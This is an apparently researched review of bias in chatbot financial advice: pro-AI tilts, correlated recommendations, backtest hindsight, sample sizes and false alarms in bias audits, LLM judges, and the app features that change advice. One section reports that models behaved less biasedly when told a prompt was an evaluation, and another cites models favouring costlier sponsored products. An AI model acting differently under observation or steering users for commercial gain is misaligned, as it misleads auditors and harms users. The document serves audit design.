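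Adding up the predictions would have given the right answer every time. The researchers note that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could do this. Many current chatbots are reasoning models, so the result may not apply to them. If it does, a user who gives a chatbot mixed news about a company may get mostly the answer the model would have given without the news.

A later paper, *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), presents a way to adjust a model's investment preference by changing a single neuron, one of the small units that make up the model. The method leaves the prompt unchanged, so it treats the preference as part of the model. The paper also cites evidence that a model's choice between two investments can depend on which one the prompt lists first. An auditor who always listed Apple first could mistake this order effect for a preference for Apple.

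### AI models that recommend AI

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether models favour their own industry. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 prompts about investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and asked for five recommendations per prompt. The models could not search the web.

AI appeared in 41% of the 275 lists about investments and usually came first when it did, with an average position of 1.3. It appeared in nearly every list about what to study or what kind of company to start.

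The 41% may understate how often AI came up when it was a possible answer. The investment prompts covered five questions, on sectors, themes, asset classes, portfolio strategies and long-term investments. AI is not an asset class or a portfolio strategy, so most of the mentions probably came from the questions about sectors and themes, which made up 40% of the prompts.

The prompts' wording also encouraged the models to mention AI. Every prompt asked for the current "top", "best" or "most promising" options, and AI was a natural answer in 2026. Trabelsi and colleagues cite another study that found such wording makes models recommend AI more often. They call their result "prominence" instead of bias, because no one can say how often AI ought to appear.

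To compare the models' estimates with known answers, the researchers asked them to estimate salaries in US government records for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by occupation, industry, state and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In another test, on 495 pairs of jobs, giving the non-AI job the title of the AI job and changing nothing else raised the estimate by 10%. The AI jobs in those pairs actually paid 2.7% more.

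In a third test, the models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications university programmes had awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for similar computing programmes, so a general bias towards technology can't fully explain the result. All 11 models were biased in the same direction in both tests.

These tests show that the models overrate AI on two measurable quantities, but neither is an investment return. A more relevant test would compare models' predictions of next year's revenue, for AI companies and for similar companies in other industries, with the actual figures. If the models overestimated revenue more for the AI companies, savers would have good reason to give less weight to the models' favourable advice about AI shares.

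### When several chatbots agree

Asking a second chatbot before buying a share helps only if the two make different mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three gave a "buy" or "sell" for the same company on the same day. Among these cases, all three said "buy" 97.0% of the time when the market had risen over roughly the previous month, and 95.6% of the time when it had fallen.

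The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which Zhang converts into an effective number of independent opinions:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03

Asking all three models was therefore little more accurate than asking one. Their majority answer gave the right direction for the next month or so 59.9% of the time, while the majority of three equally accurate but independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time.

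The high correlation follows almost automatically from the unanimous answers, since models that all recommend buying must be all right or all wrong. The correlation is therefore not separate evidence of a shared flaw. The 189 cases are also unusual because Zhang's records leave out "hold" recommendations, so any day on which one model advised waiting drops out of the comparison. Of DeepSeek's 746 recommendations, 27.5% were to sell, compared with 1.8% of Claude's. The three models therefore disagreed more than the 97% suggests.

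Optimism about shares can be justified, because shares rise more often than they fall. In Zhang's data, the companies' shares rose in 53% of the periods that followed a rising market. When all three models recommended buying at such times, they were right 62% of the time. Zhang, who chose the list of successful technology companies, also made daily recommendations by hand and was no less optimistic than the models, with 830 buys and only three sells.

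Agreement among chatbots is dangerous when their shared view is wrong. Between October 7 and November 20, 2026, Nvidia fell by 47% and the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 20%. An investor with a third of a share portfolio in Nvidia would have lost 16% of the portfolio from that holding alone. If three chatbots had all recommended Nvidia, the investment would have felt safer than it was.

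Zhi and colleagues found that the lists of shares from any two models overlapped by at most 39%, even though most of the models put large amounts into Apple and Microsoft. An investor who asks a second chatbot may therefore get different smaller holdings but the same few large ones.

### Why backtests can flatter a model

Researchers often judge a recommended portfolio with a backtest, which calculates how it would have performed in the past. The result can be misleading if the model's training data includes information about that period.

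In the earlier example of 100 companies with identical prospects, ten did very well by luck and received most of the press coverage. Suppose those ten quadrupled in value and the other 90 stayed flat, for an average return of 30%. If a model trained on that coverage recommends the ten winners, a backtest over the same years shows a return of 300%. Someone who follows the advice from then on can expect no higher return than from any other ten of the companies.

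In the early GPT-4 study, Fieberg and colleagues calculated returns over the 77 months to May 2023. GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021, so it covered the first 57 of those months. For the young, risk-tolerant American, GPT-4's portfolio earned an average of 0.73% a month, compared with 0.48% for the professional service's portfolio. GPT-4's portfolio held much more in American shares, which did unusually well in those years. GPT-4 may have recommended them partly because of that success, in which case its higher return in the backtest partly reflects hindsight. After an adjustment for common types of market risk, the two portfolios performed about equally well.

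Researchers can avoid this by measuring returns only after the model has given its advice. Winder and colleagues did so for 18 months from July 2023. After adjusting for volatility, the returns on ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios did not differ significantly from the world fund's, and Copilot's were worse. A boom in technology shares during those months should have helped portfolios full of them, so even a test free of hindsight can depend on one favourable period.

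Hindsight can also enter through the researchers' choices. The best of 50 strategies will usually look good on the data used to pick it, even if all 50 are worthless. A list of companies that are large today leaves out those that failed. Zhang cites work by Li, Kim and colleagues, who dealt with these problems and found that the apparent advantage of model-based strategies weakened over longer periods and across more companies.

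### What could cause the tilts

Zhi et al. and Lee et al. both suggest that the models learned their biases from training text that mentions large, well-known companies more often. This is plausible, but neither team examined any training text. The strongest support is that GPT-3.5 and the 11 models in the pro-AI study showed their biases without searching the web, so search results can't be the only cause.

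Search could still add to a tilt, because a chatbot that looks up "best investments now" will find articles about whatever has risen recently. When Ross and Lo made newer GPT models search, the portfolios for different clients became more alike. An auditor could measure search's effect on the tilt by asking the same questions with search on and off and comparing the amounts in American and technology shares.

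Zhi and colleagues also suggest that companies might one day pay for recommendations, as they pay for placement in search engines, but they present no evidence that this has happened. Payment seems unlikely to explain their own results, since the models came from six developers in two countries and most of them favoured the same two companies.

A model trained on the same public news that investors read has no obvious advantage over the market, and none of these studies shows a lasting one. A tilt towards technology companies, for example, might still be a sound forecast if they grow faster than investors expect. But a forecast can't justify recommending a more expensive fund when a cheaper one holds the same shares.

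The wording of the prompt probably explains much of the difference between studies. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) added biased instructions to requests for portfolios, and the model usually followed them. It put 45% of one aggressive investor's money into a single technology fund when told to favour technology, and all of a conservative investor's money into one bond fund when told to stick with a default option. People who have read about a boom may ask for similarly biased portfolios without realising it.

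The other experiments used milder wording, but most still asked for ticker symbols, individual shares or the best investments "right now". Ordinary users rarely write this way. When Choukhmane and colleagues used real people's questions, GPT-5.2 directed most of the risky investments into broad share funds, and few of those people would have received a portfolio with a third in Apple.

Broad funds can still leave a portfolio tilted towards one country. An S&P 500 fund is cheap and holds about 500 companies, but all of them are listed in the United States. The GPT-4 portfolio with 78% of its shares in American companies consisted entirely of low-cost index-style funds. An auditor who checked only whether a chatbot recommended such funds would have missed its country tilt.

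## What size and kind of bias an audit can detect

An auditor can miss a bias by measuring the wrong thing, as when a country tilt is hidden inside broad funds, or by collecting too few answers. Chatbots rarely give exactly the same answer to a question twice. With GPT-5.2, two answers to the same prompt usually differ by more than the average gap that audits have found between men and women.

### How much answers to one prompt vary

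Choukhmane and colleagues measured this variation by sending each survey respondent's messages to GPT-5.2 five times. They calculated the standard deviation of the five answers, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. The median across respondents was 6.5 percentage points for the recommended equity share and $3,220 for recommended spending for the year.

Little of this variation came from the second model, which converted the written advice into numbers. When it converted the same advice five times, the standard deviations were only 1.6 points and $335. An auditor can't remove the rest by turning down GPT-5.2's randomness, because OpenAI doesn't give users that setting.

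The models in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* look much steadier, since each gave most of the invented clients the same portfolio all five times. But they could choose only 30%, 60% or 90% in shares, and such coarse options hide both small random variations and small biases.

A user who sends GPT-5.2 one prompt that says "man" and one that says "woman" learns almost nothing about whether the model is biased. If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, half of all such pairs will differ by more than 6 points even when the label has no effect, and more than a quarter will differ by at least 10 points. If the model recommends 1.8 points less to women on average, the woman will still get the higher figure 42% of the time.

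### How many answers an audit needs

Researchers usually plan a study around two risks. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of noticing a gap of a given size if it exists. The second figure is called the study's power. For a comparison of two averages, the number of answers needed is:

answers per label = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gap)²

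The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect the 1.8-point gap that Foltyn and Olsson found, an auditor of GPT-5.2 would need:

2 × 7.85 × 42.25 ÷ 3.24 ≈ 205 answers per label

Detecting a gap of 0.54 points, the label effect that Choukhmane and colleagues estimated, would take about 2,270. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number required.

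The same formula can run backwards. Given the number of answers, it shows the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the study would probably notice:

| Answers per label | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11.5 points |
| 10 | 8.1 points |
| 50 | 3.6 points |
| 205 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points |
| 2,270 | 0.5 points |

These figures assume that answers vary equally for both labels, that each answer is independent of the others, and that the standard deviation is 6.5 points. The last assumption is the weakest, because GPT-5.2's answers varied more than that for half of the respondents. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the number of answers needed rises from 205 to 485. The 6.5 points also describe a person's whole portfolio after a year of advice, including existing investments that GPT-5.2 usually left alone, so its answers about how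 to split a new sum of money could vary more. The 2,270 is a rough guide because the 0.54 points describe a one-year change in broad share funds only.

#### Many prompts or many repeats

If all 205 answers came from one prompt, the result would apply to only one invented client. An auditor can make the result apply more widely by writing more prompts and repeating each one less.

Suppose the true gap varies between clients, with an average of 1.8 points and a standard deviation of 3. An auditor who sends 200 different prompts once with each label has a minimum detectable effect of about 1.9 points for the average client. An auditor who sends 10 prompts 20 times with each label gets as many answers, but the minimum detectable effect is 3.2 points because ten clients are a poor sample of all clients. If the second auditor treats the 200 answers per label as independent, the minimum detectable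 effect will be wrongly calculated as 1.8 points.

Treating repeated queries to one model as independent observations is a mistake called pseudoreplication, and cheap automated queries make it easy to commit. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, warns that repeated queries to one model provide less information than the same number of independent observations. It recommends simulating the whole study in advance to estimate its statistical power. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit with about 2 billion results, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant. The researchers therefore averaged the results for each entity and compared the averages.

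### What a finding of no difference rules out

When an audit detects no gap, the true gap may be zero or merely too small for the audit to notice. The tests of gender in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* show how much room this can leave:

| Model | Odds ratio, women compared with men | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.11 | 0.83 to 1.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.26 | 1.00 to 1.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.44 | 1.20 to 1.73 |

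*Odds ratios for a riskier portfolio. Above 1 means riskier advice for women.*

The researchers detected an effect only in Claude. But the range for GPT-5.5 includes 1.44, so its true effect could be as large as the one they estimated for Claude. They calculated a minimum detectable effect of 1.51 for GPT-5.5, so the study would often have missed a smaller effect.

Even a minimum detectable effect of 1.51 is optimistic, because it assumes that the five answers about each client are independent. In the worst case, the repeated answers add no information and the minimum is about 2.5.

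Such an effect matters most for clients near the dividing line between two portfolios. If a man is equally likely to get the portfolio with 60% in equities or the one with 90%, an odds ratio of 1.48 would raise an otherwise identical woman's chance of getting the riskier one to about 60%. That would add about 3 percentage points to her average equity share. An odds ratio of 0.83 would subtract about 1.4 points. Few of the invented clients were that close to a dividing line, so the average gap across all of them was probably less than a point. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 has no large average gap when the prompt spells out a client's finances, but weak evidence about borderline clients.

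A null result is more convincing when the report names the smallest gap that would matter and shows that the data exclude it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in a test of whether models rank minority applicants lower based on the names in job applications, loan applications and patient descriptions. They set the limit at 0.067 places in a ranking of four, the largest penalty in an earlier study. Their original hiring test was too small to exclude a penalty of that size, but after making it five times as large, they could rule out any penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. They did not enlarge the loan and patient tests, which could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places respectively, so those tests could have missed a penalty of 0.067 places.

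The researchers also tested the audit itself by planting disparities of known size in the patient rankings. On their scale, they measured planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. They measured disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error that included zero. An auditor of financial advice could run the same test by subtracting 2 points from a random half of the recommended equity shares and checking whether the analysis detects the difference.

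*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which concerns tests of a model's internal workings, recommends calculating statistical power before an audit and labelling a null result "underpowered" if the sample was too small. The same label would help readers of chatbot audits, where a finding of "no bias detected" can be based on ten answers or ten thousand.

### False alarms from many comparisons

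An audit that makes many comparisons will usually find something. If a model has no bias at all, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Chatterjee and colleagues made 42 comparisons in their study of seven chatbots. With 42 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95⁴² ≈ 88%

On average there would be about two. Articles about the study quote the largest differences, which chance is most likely to have exaggerated.

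The largest gap, reported by Quartz, was between the 75% in bonds that DeepSeek recommended for a Black man and the 30% it recommended for a white man or woman. If DeepSeek's answers vary about as much as GPT-5.2's, that 45-point gap is nearly five times the standard deviation of the difference between two answers, too large to be plausibly due to chance even in 42 attempts. But some chatbots may switch between standard portfolios, such as a "conservative" one with 75% in bonds and a "balanced" one with 30%. If DeepSeek chose each half of the time regardless of race, the answers for two demographic labels would differ by 45 points in about half of single-answer comparisons.

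#### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 42 tests, a result counts only if its p-value (the chance of a result at least that large when there is no true gap) is below about 0.12%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. To detect a 1.8-point gap in each comparison, an auditor of GPT-5.2 would need about 435 answers per label instead of 205.

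The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a higher limit for each successive one, so that on average no more than a chosen percentage of the reported gaps are false. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to their 36 planned tests.

Whether an effect is statistically significant can depend on which tests a researcher corrects for together. Agliata and Hasso corrected for two demographic tests, gender and ethnicity, within each model, and Gemini's ethnicity effect was significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.035. Correcting for all six demographic tests across the three models would raise it to about 0.087, above the usual limit of 0.05. Claude's gender effect would still be significant, although this correction doesn't account for the repeated answers. Choosing the set of tests before collecting the data prevents a researcher from picking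 the set that gives the more interesting result.

#### Checks that need no formula

Auditors can also guard against false alarms by changing a word that shouldn't matter. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports 330 tests of whether changing a personal detail in a case also changed a model's decision. At the 5% level, 330 tests would produce 16 or 17 false alarms on average if no model had any bias. To guard against these, the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg method and also made 20 random word changes of the same length in the same part of each case. In financial advice, an auditor might compare the effect of swapping "man" for "woman" with that of swapping "Tuesday" for "Thursday". If both move the equity share by 2 points, the gender gap is probably noise.

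Auditors who don't know in advance which group might get worse advice can search one half of the data for gaps, then use the other half to check any they find. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested this approach by shuffling the errors that models made on a reading test, so any pattern in them was due to chance. With one version of the method, the search reported a pattern in 22.6% of the shuffled datasets. Checking those patterns on the other half of the data reduced the rate to 8.4%.

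An error in an audit's design can look like bias in the model. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in a follow-up test, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers had mistakenly put Black names on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 points under the original instructions, against 3.39 for the applications with white names. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of models as judges in court cases, criticizes earlier fairness research for largely ignoring the question of which patterns were only noise.

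### Why the audits disagree

Chance and sample size don't account for all of the disagreement between audits of financial advice. The main gender studies also differ in what they told the models and what they measured:

| Study | Clue to gender | Financial facts in the prompt | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan | Label | No amounts of money | Money the model assumed people had | Men's average 60% higher before advice, 47% after |
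| Foltyn and Olsson | Label | Few or many | Percentage in share funds | Women 1.8 points lower, less with more facts |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Label | Whatever real people wrote | One-year change in percentage in broad share funds | Women 0.54 points lower |
| Etgar and colleagues | Occupation | Age, salary and sum to invest | Whether the model suggested alternative investments | 24 points less often in female-dominated jobs |
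| Agliata and Hasso | Name | Full profile | Choice of three portfolios | Riskier for women in one model, no detected gap in two |

Gaps tend to be smaller when the prompt contains more financial facts. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, where the models and the outcome stay the same. Foltyn and Olsson's gap narrowed when they added information about the investor. Salinas and colleagues found gaps between sellers' names that almost vanished when the prompt stated what the bicycle or house was worth. Agliata and Hasso suggest that their own effects were small for the same reason, since a name has little influence when the prompt includes a full profile.

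This explanation can't account for Claude's riskier advice to women. It also doesn't fit the occupation study well, because those prompts stated a salary and a sum to invest. However, that study counted suggestions instead of measuring the percentage invested in shares.

Agliata and Hasso's study differs from Foltyn and Olsson's in at least four ways: it used newer models, names instead of labels, full profiles and a choice of only three portfolios. Any of these could have reduced the measured gap. Having more facts in the prompt probably explains a good part of the difference between the two results, but comparing the studies can't show how much.

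An auditor could settle this by asking a single model for a percentage to hold in shares and comparing the gender gap in short and full versions of the same prompts. Detecting a fall in the gap from 1.8 to 0.9 points would take about 1,640 answers for each combination of label and version, or roughly 6,600 in total, far fewer than the 14.8 million prompts in the study by Tonneau and colleagues. Repeating the test with names in place of labels would show how much the choice of cue matters.

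#### Rating one person or ranking several

The format of the question can also change the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how models distribute charitable aid. The models favoured people with minority names when rating one appeal at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when ranking several appeals side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical care and did not find it. When they reran Lukk's original appeals on their five newer models, the results pointed in the same directions as before, but chance could explain them. The reversal may therefore depend on something particular to those appeals. It may also depend on forcing models to rank equal candidates, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

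In one study, the order of the list mattered at least as clearly as race. The first applicant in a list ranked 0.11 places higher on average. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the margins of error were too wide to establish which was larger. Asking again with the order changed can help reveal this effect, whether someone is asking a chatbot to compare three funds or auditing it by asking it to compare three clients.

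### When a model recognises a test

An audit could also understate a bias if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, which greatly reduced the bias of almost every model. They concluded that the models had mostly not suspected a test without the note, because otherwise adding it would have changed little. The experiment did not involve gender or race, but it suggests that audits for those biases could be affected in the same way.

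The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested readily recognised the classic side-by-side test, but they also called it a fairness test when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They may have been reacting to four otherwise identical applications. They also ranked all the copies equally, both when the names suggested different races and when only a hobby changed. An auditor might read those ties as proof of fairness, but they show only that a model can recognise copies.

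How often models appear to recognise a test also depends on how researchers ask them. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they labelled 70% of the disguised tests as tests of fairness, compared with 2% when they answered in their own words. They also chose that label for 74% of requests that compared no racial groups, so the list probably influenced their answers.

When the models saw only one application at a time, none of their own descriptions mentioned fairness or bias. This is good news for audits of financial advice, which normally send one client's question per conversation. But "I am a woman" at the start of a question about index funds may stand out more than a name on a job application. An auditor could place the label among other personal details, then show the model the prompt in a new conversation and ask what it was for. As a second check, the auditor could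 add a note to some prompts saying that they are part of an evaluation. If the gender gap shrinks in those prompts, the model can suppress it, and the gap in the prompts without the note is the better guide to what users get.

### When another model judges the answers

A number such as "68% in shares" is easy to compare, but tone, warnings and product suggestions are not. Many auditors therefore have a second model read the answers and score them for bias. This saves a lot of human reading but adds the second model's errors to the audit.

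If a judge scores every answer one point too low, the difference in scores between answers given to men and women stays the same. Errors that affect one group more than the other distort that difference, and they could easily arise by accident. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that models' scores shift with features such as length, an appeal to authority or a claim that most people agree. If a chatbot gives women longer answers with more reassurance, the judge may score those answers differently even when the financial advice is the same.

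*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found, using simulated data, that standard tests on LLM judges' raw scores produced false alarms far more often than the expected 5% of the time under several kinds of judge bias. Correcting the scores with a sample of human ratings brought the rate back to about 5%.

As a simplified example of the correction, suppose that a judge rates the suitability of thousands of answers and gives an average of 7.0 out of 10 for men and 6.6 for women. People then rate a random 200 of the answers, and their ratings average 0.1 points higher than the judge's for men and 0.4 points higher for women. The corrected averages are 7.1 and 7.0, so three-quarters of the apparent gap came from the judge. The margin of error has to allow for the small human sample, and it would be wider with 20 human ratings than with 200.

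Human ratings are also imperfect. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, people agreed only moderately with one another and with the model judge. After seeing the judge's reasoning in cases where they had disagreed with it, they often accepted its label as reasonable. Human reviewers should therefore rate the answers before they see the judge's label, or the agreement will look better than it is. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that a judge followed the general trend of human ratings, but people used a narrower range. Such a judge could rank two chatbots correctly but exaggerate the difference between them.

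AI judges also sometimes give different verdicts on the same answer. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini checked 200 answers for stereotypes twice, with its randomness set to the minimum, and its verdict changed in 6% of cases. These were mainly long answers near the cut-off between "stereotyped" and "not stereotyped". Audits of financial advice may have the same problem, because the advice tends to come in long answers and its biases are often borderline.

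Mahajan's judge flagged bias in at least 94% of paired answers. A 6% rate of inconsistency could not explain this result, but the judge could still have produced it by routinely misclassifying ordinary differences in wording as bias.

An auditor avoids most of these difficulties by asking the second model only to extract a number. In the repeated conversions of GPT-5.2's advice, this step added little noise compared with the variation in the advice itself. However, the audit misses everything in the advice that the number leaves out.

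### Whether a gender difference is unfair

Even a large, well-designed audit can't establish through statistics alone whether a difference in advice is unfair. If a model recommends fewer shares to women than to men with the same stated finances, some researchers would call this discrimination, while others think it could be a reasonable response to missing information.

The defence begins with average differences between men and women that matter for investing. Choukhmane and colleagues say that a model may use gender as a signal of risk preferences or job risk, and cite a 2009 review of gender differences by Croson and Gneezy. Women also live longer on average. An adviser who knew nothing else about two clients might make fewer mistakes by using these averages.

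These three reasons don't all support the same advice. Lower average risk tolerance would justify fewer shares. A longer life requires more savings and, if anything, gives an investor more time to recover from a crash. Job risk could justify more shares or fewer, depending on whether the woman is a nurse or a freelance designer. Someone who defends a gap needs to give the reason that applies, and it has to fit the gap's direction. For instance, women's lower average risk tolerance can't justify Claude's riskier advice to them.

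The main objection is that a group average is a poor guide to an individual. Choukhmane and colleagues call gender "a coarse signal", citing Filippin and Crosetto's 2016 reassessment of gender differences in attitudes to risk. In the earlier example, 60% of men and 40% of women were risk-tolerant. A model that treated every man as risk-tolerant and every woman as cautious would be wrong about 40% of each group, only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

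A chatbot can also ask a woman about her attitude to risk, which would give it better information than guessing from her gender. It can ask about her job security and savings too. Life expectancy is harder, because nobody knows their own, but questions about health and smoking would help.

Defenders reply that people's answers about risk are unreliable, since many of the Americans who were asked the same question twice answered it differently. When answers contain errors, a client's gender still helps predict risk tolerance even after the client has answered. In the earlier example where one record in five was wrong, a "risk-tolerant" label was correct for 86% of men but only 73% of women. A model optimized only for accuracy would therefore still treat men and women with the same answers differently.

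So accuracy alone can't settle whether it is acceptable to give a risk-tolerant woman worse advice, based on what other women prefer, if this makes the advice better on average. Some think it is, but Agliata and Hasso argue that gender and ethnicity should not affect a portfolio once the client's financial profile is known. Their case is stronger for a conversation than for a one-off form, because a chatbot can ask any client, man or woman, a follow-up question when an answer seems unreliable.

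The inference is also hidden from the user, which both sides could agree is a separate problem. A human planner who assumes that a client is cautious will often say so, and the client can object. A chatbot's user can object only if the model states its assumption, as Choukhmane and colleagues think it ideally should. Otherwise, she would have to run hundreds of prompts with the other label to discover that the model had made an assumption.

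Audits can test the defence, though they can't settle the moral question. A gap that arises only because the model guesses risk tolerance should disappear when prompts state it clearly, and a model that accounts for women's longer life expectancy should advise them to save more. The evidence so far doesn't fully support either explanation. The gap Foltyn and Olsson found persisted with richer information, and the estimated effect of a "woman" label was to reduce the saving GPT-5.2 recommended, though chance could explain this.

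### What the answers alone can't show

An auditor can't tell from a model's answers alone, however many they collect, whether pretraining or post-training caused a gap. That takes access to the training text or earlier versions of the model. The auditor also can't tell from the answers why a gap is absent. Agliata and Hasso point out that their null results could mean that a model never learned a bias or that its developer added a safeguard against one. The difference matters to users because a safeguard that works for names in a tidy profile might fail when someone mentions being a widow halfway through a long message.

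Tests that compare groups can also miss advice that is equally bad for everyone. Imagine a model that puts 50% of every client's savings in shares, whether the client is a 25-year-old saving for retirement or a 64-year-old who will need the money next year. It would pass every gender and race test in this section. Its average might match that of a good adviser who recommends 80% to the first client and 20% to the second. After most models gave cautious advice in its comparison with private bankers, King's College London warned regulators and investors not to "mistake caution for suitability" and recommended testing each model client by client instead of relying on averages.

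Such a test needs a standard of good advice, and experts disagree about the details. The models that Agliata and Hasso tested also gave conflicting answers on whether education savings should carry more or less risk than retirement savings. Comparing the answers given to mothers and fathers would not show which view was right.

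## Checks on services in use and the rules that apply to them

Most of the audits above sent prompts directly to a model through its developer's programming interface. Apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini add several components to the model, and each can change the advice. Few outsiders have tested these services as customers use them. No law in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union or India appears to require a bias audit of a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice.

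### What an app adds to a model

The first addition is memory, which can carry a user's name or gender from an old conversation into a new one. An audit that starts each conversation without memory would miss any gap in advice this causes. Memory can also close a gap, because the model has less to infer if the app has saved a user's income, savings and attitude to losses. To test for both effects, an auditor could open many accounts, reveal a name or occupation in one conversation and ask for advice in a later one.

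The company running an app also gives the model instructions that users don't see. These might tell the model to treat everyone alike, to be careful with risky investments or to mention the company's own funds. They can affect what people buy, as happened on the wealth-management platform that Baldinger studied. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) also cites tests in which commercial incentives led models to favour more expensive sponsored products. An auditor who uses the programming interface normally writes their own instructions or uses none, so the results may not apply to the app.

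Some assistants are much easier to inspect because an examiner could read every response they can give. Bank of America's Erica, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, chooses from responses that people wrote in advance, according to Greubel and colleagues.

Web search brings in text from outside the training data. If an app turned a woman's question into a search for "best investments for women", it would find different articles than if it searched for "best investments". Running the same search for everyone could make men's and women's answers more similar, because they would draw on the same results. The model may also find a good source but not follow it. When the British consumer group Which? asked Copilot a travel question, Copilot listed Which? as a source but gave different advice.

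Most audits test only a chatbot's first reply, but a real conversation can continue. Asking about risk tolerance before recommending a portfolio could remove differences in advice between groups that came from the chatbot guessing it. But the chatbot might also ask men about their goals and women about their worries, and the differences could then grow with each turn. To test this, auditors need a simulated client that answers consistently, such as a second model given a fixed set of facts about the client's life.

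Finally, apps change often. In *The Mills Review*, a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. A company can replace the model behind an app without changing the app's name, and it may give paying users a better model than free users. The audit of seven free chatbots in August 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what their users get today. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts after every update would be more useful than a single large study.

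### OpenAI's test on real conversations

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran the largest published test of how an app treats its users. They took the user's first message from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies with different names stored in the chatbot's memory. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* reports results for six models on 66 kinds of task, using names associated with two genders and four races. Another model compared the replies and judged whether any differences reflected a harmful stereotype, and human raters checked some of its judgments.

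OpenAI's own summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, reports that less than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The researchers also found that post-training had substantially reduced these biases, which supports the idea that raters can remove some of what a model picks up in pretraining.

The test used messages written by real users, and the names reached the model as they do in the product, which few outside audits can match. But it was not designed to find small differences in financial advice. Suppose ChatGPT recommended putting 70% in shares to users called James and 68% to users called Emily. Neither reply would contain a stereotype, so the judge would probably pass every pair, even though the average gap would be larger than the one Foltyn and Olsson found. The test also used only the first message, so it missed anything that happens later in a conversation,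 and OpenAI has since replaced all six models.

OpenAI could adapt the method by selecting real questions about investing, varying the stored name and recording what share of the portfolio each reply recommends putting in stocks. No developer appears to have published such a test.

### Tests by consumer groups and regulators

Consumer groups have posed as customers to test whether chatbots' financial answers are correct. In 2025, Which? asked several chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British tax-free account for savings or investments, and the annual limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error. Laughlin warned in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT's answer could lead someone to break the tax rules. In a later test, Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common questions about personal finance.

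None of these tests compared groups of users, but the ISA question would make a good bias audit because it has a right answer. A tester could send it from accounts with men's and women's names and count how often the chatbot corrects the mistake. If it did so in 60% of replies to men's names and 50% of replies to women's, different preferences would not justify the gap. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 385 replies per group, at the usual 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate.

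Financial regulators have done less, and none appears to have published a paired-prompt audit of the chatbots that most people use. The FCA runs voluntary programmes in which financial firms can try out AI systems with its support, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on them for examples of good and poor practice.

The Mills review recommended that the FCA build its own capability to assess models, so that it doesn't rely only on what firms and developers report. The capability would cover general-purpose models, but the review advised against turning it into a certification service, so consumers would not get a list of approved chatbots.

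### Who has the data

Developers have the conversations, the hidden instructions and the earlier versions of their models, but they often don't know a user's gender, race or savings, or what the user did with the advice. A bank or investment platform knows its clients' ages, holdings and trades, but it has data only on its own clients and may have no access to the inner workings of a model it rents.

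Studies of whether clients follow AI advice have therefore depended on financial firms, as Baldinger's did. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a large European savings bank gave real customers investment advice produced either by AI alone or by AI together with a banker who had the final say. The researchers found no sign that the bankers made the AI's advice worse by overriding it. Greubel and colleagues cite evidence that involving a human adviser can make customers more willing to follow AI-generated advice. If this effect is stronger for one group than another, groups given the same advice could still end up with unequal portfolios.

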